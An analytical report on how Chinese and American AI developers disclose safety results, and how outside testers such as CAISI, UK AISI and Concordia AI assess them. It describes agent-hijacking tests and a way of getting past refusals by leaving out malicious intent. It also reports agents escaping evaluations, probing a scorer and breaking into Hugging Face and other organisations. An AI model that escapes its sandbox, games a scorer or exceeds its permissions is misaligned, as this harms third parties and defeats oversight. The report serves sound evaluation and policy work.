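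The new department is called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Its head, Yan Lin, reports to Wu Yonghui, who leads Seed. Lianhe Zaobao reported that the department will write rules for model behaviour, build safety evaluations, train models to follow the rules and monitor risks. It will also address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

ByteDance is recruiting ten AI safety researchers, mainly in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. Seed, ByteDance's AI research division, promised the team computing power comparable to that of the teams building its frontier models. If ByteDance keeps that promise, the team will not have the shortage of computing power that others described in Shanghai.

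The change is partly a reorganisation, since the existing Responsible AI team and some of the chat team are moving into the new department. Even so, a separate department may make publication more likely, because its staff will work mainly on safety and ByteDance plans to work with outside researchers and evaluators.

### Are weaker models a reason to publish less?

A developer whose model trails the frontier may see little need to test it for severe risks. Moonshot used a version of this argument to justify releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If this explanation is right, Chinese companies will disclose more as their models improve.

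Recent launches partly support this. The Future of Life Institute found no details of biological or chemical tests for DeepSeek V4, GLM-5 or Qwen3.5 Max. Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba all addressed severe misuse when they launched GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max later in 2026, though only Zhipu and Moonshot gave test results.

DeepSeek is a counterexample. It reported on R1's safety in detail, but the evaluation chapters for the newer V4 have no heading for safety.

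The comparison between R1 and OpenAI's o1 also fits this explanation poorly. Singer describes R1 as competitive with o1 on a range of benchmarks. OpenAI rated o1 a "medium" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published no such rating for R1, even though R1's open weights made any dangerous ability harder to contain.

A defender of the explanation could reply that a model's rank matters more than its absolute ability. OpenAI had announced the stronger o3 before R1 appeared, so DeepSeek could assume that R1 added little to the danger. That reasonably explains DeepSeek's incentives, but it is a poor reason not to test, because a model can help someone make a weapon even if another model would help more.

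The events of 2026 also make it hard to isolate the effect of capability on disclosure. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and governments and the press began paying more attention to what agents could do. Chinese companies may have disclosed more because their own models had improved, because the incident had alarmed them, or both.

### Can state testing take the place of company reports?

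Chinese companies might also publish less because other organisations do the safety work. The 2024 list of leading research groups suggests that universities lead much of the country's safety research. Graylin and colleagues describe a network of laboratories, standards bodies and evaluators with different specialities, and Triolo considers this arrangement typical of how China governs important technologies.

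CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, runs one of the main testing programmes. Companies register their products voluntarily. CAICT scheduled the 2026 tests for June and July and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results afterwards, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

The programme can produce worrying findings. In July 2025, CAICT reported on the coding safety of 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen team, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". The tests measured, among other things, how often a non-professional could get complete attack code from a model.

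CAICT kept most of the results anonymous, so a customer could not tell whether a particular model was one of the two high-risk ones. It also reported that the rate of harmful answers from a Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke them, but did not name the model.

This arrangement may encourage companies to take part, since a bad result will not embarrass them in public. It gives them private feedback and may inform officials. But anonymous results cannot replace a system card, because readers can't tell which model the results describe.

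The range of published tests has also varied. CAICT's first benchmark, in April 2024, tested models for desire for power and hostility to humanity, among other things. The update for early 2025 covered only hallucinations, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. All 15 models tested had hallucination rates above 10%.

CAICT broadened the benchmark again in February 2026, adding deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. AI Safety in China notes that the tests planned for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. The first results were for agents that run on devices such as phones. These agents rarely produced harmful text, but many had trouble refusing malicious tasks.

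Shanghai AI Lab has the technical skill to do more, but Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's model before release, and none that its results automatically affect regulatory approval. An outside laboratory without that access cannot supply what a company does not publish.

The American experience also suggests that outside testing does not simply replace publication by the companies. METR and government bodies test American models, and the companies still publish their own results. Outside testing can even add to what a company publishes, as METR's summary in the card for Opus 5.5 did.

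### What each side gains by publishing

Publishing safety research can improve a company's reputation. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute raised the charge of "safety-washing", meaning that companies present their products as safer than the alternatives when the largest risks differ only marginally. If this is right, companies can be expected to publish reassuring results, keep their thresholds vague and oppose laws that would bind them.

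Some of OpenAI's conduct fits that prediction. The institute's reviewers criticised it for opposing SB 53, reversing its position on the Illinois legislation within a month and having a connection to the political fundraising group Leading the Future. They also described Google DeepMind as largely uncooperative on policy, despite its chief executive's public warnings about AI. A company can use voluntary publications to argue that it does not need regulation.

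Anthropic fits this explanation less well. It publishes the most, and the institute considers its engagement with safety legislation generally positive. Both could help its reputation, but the unflattering results in its card for Opus 5.5 suggest that reputation is only one of several motives.

Chinese developers seem to have weaker incentives to publish. Graylin and colleagues report that these companies generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority of their own. A company with that attitude has little reason to do more than satisfy the regulator.

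Commercial pressure could change what Chinese companies publish. They earn little at home from text chatbots and increasingly depend on foreign customers, who may want evidence that an agent will not leak their data or exceed its permissions. ByteDance's Seed team already believes that safety affects whether customers can use a model on a large scale, according to Lianhe Zaobao.

Developers that release model weights may also have a reason to keep bad results private. A closed developer that finds a dangerous ability can restrict access and advertise the restriction as a safeguard, but for a developer that plans to release the weights, the same finding is an argument against the release. Graylin notes reports from July 2026 that the Chinese government was considering limits on exports of advanced models. Evidence that a model could help people build weapons might make such limits more likely.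 This incentive is plausible, but no company has given it as a reason for withholding results.

Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it kept its plan for controlling very advanced AI internal because the field was changing quickly and solutions remained uncertain. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their plans despite the same uncertainty.

### Which explanations can the evidence separate?

The most useful distinction is between companies that do not test and companies that test but do not publish. A lack of chips or concern would explain not testing, while filing rules and commercial caution would explain not publishing. DeepSeek appears to have run evaluations without publishing them, but the evidence is second-hand, and outsiders do not know how many other companies do the same.

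American law and access to chips are not enough to make a company a strong publisher on safety. xAI is subject to California's law and faces no American export controls on chips. It has published a framework but ranks below Zhipu and Alibaba in the institute's index, so the management's priorities must matter too.

Law is much harder to separate from commercial incentives in China. If a company works on safety mainly to get permission to launch, the law creates the incentive. A shortage of staff is also hard to distinguish from reliance on universities and state testers, since a company that expects others to do the research has less reason to hire researchers.

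ByteDance is the best near-term test of these explanations, because it is adding staff and computing power while the filing rules stay the same. If it publishes detailed results on weapons and loss of control with its next major model, resources and organisation were probably a large part of the problem. If it runs those tests but does not publish the results, the legal and commercial explanations will look stronger.

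## Do outside tests bear out what the companies publish?

Outside tests tend to support the safety results that Chinese developers have published. DeepSeek's own jailbreak figures for R1 without its filter, for example, are nearly as bad as the American government's figures for a later version. But there is often little to compare. When the American government tested GLM-5.2 for hacking, agent hijacking and refusals, Zhipu had published no results on any of them.

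### Who runs the tests

CAISI has run the most detailed tests of Chinese models. It is part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models. In NIST's September 2025 announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the results show "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Axios reported in August 2026 that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. A bad result for a Chinese model would help justify such rules.

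However, CAISI also publishes findings that favour Chinese developers, and it describes its methods at length. It assessed Kimi K3 with the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Britain's interests differ from those of the United States. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that Britain should not copy American restrictions, because British start-ups need cheap open-weight models.

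The private testers have interests too. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, argues against openly releasing dangerous capabilities. The company Irregular tests models for paying clients, including American developers. Concordia AI advises companies on their safety frameworks.

### GLM-5.2

Zhipu released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded them and ran the model on its own servers. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the results with Zhipu's claims.

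| Area | Zhipu's claim | CAISI's finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | Roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test |
| Hacking | None | Similar to Opus 4.6 |
| Hijacked agents | None | No public attack succeeded; automated attacks took longer than on other open-weight models, but less time than on closed American ones |
| Refusals | None | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests; answered more sensitive biology questions than American models |

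CAISI also reproduced two of Zhipu's scores, in science and mathematics, so Zhipu's published numbers look sound where CAISI checked them. Its comparison with Claude, however, looks generous.

In the hijacking test, CAISI hid malicious instructions in a simulated office's emails, calendar events and documents, then checked whether the agent followed them. It tried 31 publicly known attacks and ran a program that searched for stronger ones.

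To test hacking refusals, CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with a public jailbreak. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that involved developing an exploit over up to 300 messages, and the model never refused. Its safeguards apparently respond more to stated bad intentions than to the work itself, so an attacker could leave the intentions out. Refusing all such work would also hurt defenders, who sometimes need it done.

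The biology test measured whether GLM-5.2 answered the questions and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct, so it can't show how much the model would help someone make a weapon. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered fewer of these questions than the other Chinese models it tested.

In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (work with both peaceful and harmful applications), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a TechCrunch report. CAISI had seen refusals in both areas. The most likely reason for the difference is the wording, since CAISI deliberately made its hacking requests sound malicious.

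Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. The refusals support Anthropic's claims about its safeguards, but they also prevented SaferAI from fully measuring what the model can do.

CAISI tested refusals in American models with the filters that ordinary customers get in place. It tested GLM-5.2 without added filters, as someone would find it after downloading the weights. This is a fair comparison for a business choosing between the two, but it does not cover Zhipu's own service, which may add protections. CAISI warns that tests through Zhipu's API could give different results.

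Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The model did better on short technical exercises than on multi-stage attacks or open-ended research on real targets.

CAISI (2026) released its assessment on 17 July, a month after the weights were released and could no longer be recalled. In August, Zhipu published three hacking benchmarks with GLM-5.3 and delayed the release of that model's weights. The outside test may have encouraged the change, but the order of events does not prove it.

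### Kimi K3

The two governments were quicker with Moonshot's model. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and four days before its own deadline for releasing the weights.

The testers first used ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws that Zhipu later used for GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

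The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the most capable American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models finished in six and seven.

A real network would probably be harder to attack, because the simulated one has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison doesn't show what a member of the public could get from the models. UK AISI and CAISI call the work preliminary, and their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench.

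Moonshot's safeguards did not stop K3 from attempting exploits or attacks, and the company did not describe reducing hacking skills until it released K3.1 Pro in October. The outside test supports Moonshot's view that its open models trail the closed ones, but only for K3, and K3.1 Pro is better at hacking by Moonshot's own measure.

Zhipu's card for GLM-5.3 lists scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, which match the governments' results. This is weak confirmation, because Zhipu may have taken its figures from those results. CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 had been 21.4% two weeks earlier. CAISI's two results differ by 3 points, more than the 0.9-point error it had stated, so a lead of two or three points on this benchmark probably means little.

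### DeepSeek, and what counts as a fault

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. R1-0528, an update of R1, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking method was used, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

DeepSeek reported that R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbroken questions without its filter and 4.3% with it. CAISI tested a later version with different questions, so its numbers need not match DeepSeek's exactly. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI ran the weights locally, which left out DeepSeek's filter. CAISI's result therefore agrees with DeepSeek's account of the downloaded model but does not test its claim about the filter.

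DeepSeek's safety report included no test comparable to CAISI's test of agents, which found that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

Outside testers have supplied some of what DeepSeek's evaluation chapters for V4 leave out. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in general capability. UK AISI reported that the model occasionally refused, but that the institute's tests of recent open-weight models were "largely unimpeded by safeguards".

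CAISI also tests how models answer political questions. It found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. In late 2025, CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and reported that the model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. That evaluation covered capabilities and censorship, but CAISI reported no test of misuse safeguards.

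A Chinese regulator could see some of the same answers as evidence that the company had followed the content rules. The two governments would disagree about whether the model had failed, even if they agreed on every measurement.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

The government tests covered one developer at a time and did not include MiniMax. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 developers worldwide, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, its account of the first results in late 2025. The platform gives each model a risk index for hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, and a higher index means more risk.

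Concordia AI built the platform partly because companies' self-assessments follow no common standard and no outsider verifies them. It adds that one-off outside tests do not track changes over time. Shanghai AI Lab had also run a common set of tests on many developers' models in 2025, but it trains its own models.

In the first results, risk had risen sharply over the previous year in all four areas. The risk indices for the GPT and Claude models stayed low, while those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell. This fits the American companies' claims about their safeguards. It is also helpful evidence for comparing Chinese and American developers, since an organisation in Beijing has no obvious reason to favour American companies.

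Concordia AI summed up the report for the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, as showing that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. Refusals alone do not protect against loss of control, because an agent can do harm while carrying out an innocent request.

Version 2.0 of the platform followed on 19 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase may come from changes to the tests between versions. Even so, the earlier finding that safeguards against misuse were improving does not mean that overall risk was falling, because a model can refuse more often and still become more dangerous if its abilities grow faster than its safeguards improve.

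### Do the American companies' claims hold up?

Outside tests mostly bear out what the companies publish about refusals, judging by CAISI, SaferAI and Concordia AI. But determined attackers can still succeed against models with high refusal rates in ordinary tests. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested, although it also found that safeguards were improving. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

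In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. They escaped by exploiting a vulnerability in OpenAI's systems and coordinated through a message board they had set up, according to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*. METR found in an August investigation that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

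Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Engadget describes them as searching for solutions to their test problems, whereas METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Either way, the agents were trying to do well on a test, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Engadget attributes the escapes at Anthropic, and similar ones at OpenAI and Meta, to an error by Irregular, the companies' evaluation partner. The error explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they used the access to break into other people's systems.

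The companies had discussed this kind of risk in earlier documents. Google DeepMind's 2025 research plan, for example, proposed limiting the damage a misaligned model could do. But Anthropic still rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment "very low" when the breaches happened. The breaches were not catastrophes, so they do not directly refute that rating, but they show that it was a poor guide to whether agents would stay within their permissions.

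The Future of Life Institute gave a more specific warning in its December 2025 index, seven months before the break-in at Hugging Face. It found that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Zhipu talked about existential risk more openly than before, but that this talk had not led to "credible internal monitoring and control interventions".

Chinese models can behave similarly. In August, the American security firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had left a UK AISI test environment through a configuration error. The model found the answer to its task on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but did not break into anyone's systems. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, argued that the publicly available model lacks guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. As a security firm, Frontier may gain from such warnings.

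The Kimi K3 incident was milder than the American ones, but it involved a model that anyone can use. The American companies had been testing unreleased models or models with deliberately weakened safeguards.

Government testers have also made mistakes. UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Its staff are among the most experienced in the field, so a small laboratory should not assume that its test environment is secure.

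### Does publishing more make a company safer?

The American companies publish more about safety, and their models refuse more harmful requests in outside tests. But these companies also keep their weights closed, add filters to their services and have more money, and any of these differences could explain why their models refuse more. Because the eight companies fall into two fairly uniform groups, we can effectively make only one comparison, which isn't enough to tell which difference is responsible.

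The exceptions also count against a simple link between how much a company publishes and how well its models do in outside tests. Google publishes far more safety work than xAI, yet Far.ai found the same kind of weakness in both companies' models. DeepSeek's report on R1 was unusually detailed for a Chinese developer and accurate about the weakness to jailbreaks, but the company's models still did very badly in CAISI's jailbreak test a few weeks after the report appeared in Nature.

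Published promises are often too vague to constrain a company much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers and found that vague commitments made it hard to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its word. The median score was about 18%, and a company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would score 54%.

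Counting incidents would be an even worse way to rank companies. Outsiders know about the American breaches largely because the companies investigated and disclosed them. A developer that keeps fewer records or publishes nothing could have had similar incidents without outsiders knowing. The American companies also run more capable agents, which may be better at escaping confinement.

Disclosure more clearly benefits everyone else. After its own incident, OpenAI built a test of whether models exceed their permissions, and other developers can copy the idea. After the Kimi K3 case, Frontier Security warned that a capable agent will find any path to the internet that testers leave open. DeepSeek's September account of agents trying to bypass safeguards during training also gives Western developers evidence from a Chinese company.

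China may rely on this flow of information more than the United States does. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that Chinese experts told Webster American developers would probably meet unexpected dangers first. Webster suggests that officials in Beijing may think this gives them time to block a risky release or require protections. That would work only if American companies report what goes wrong and someone in China checks whether the next open model has the same fault.

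Comparing successive models from one company would be better evidence than comparing countries. Zhipu published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2 but three for GLM-5.3, and it evaluated the newer model's safety for two more weeks before releasing the weights. CAISI could test whether the model's safeguards improved along with Zhipu's disclosure by giving GLM-5.3 the ten exploit-development tasks that GLM-5.2 never refused.
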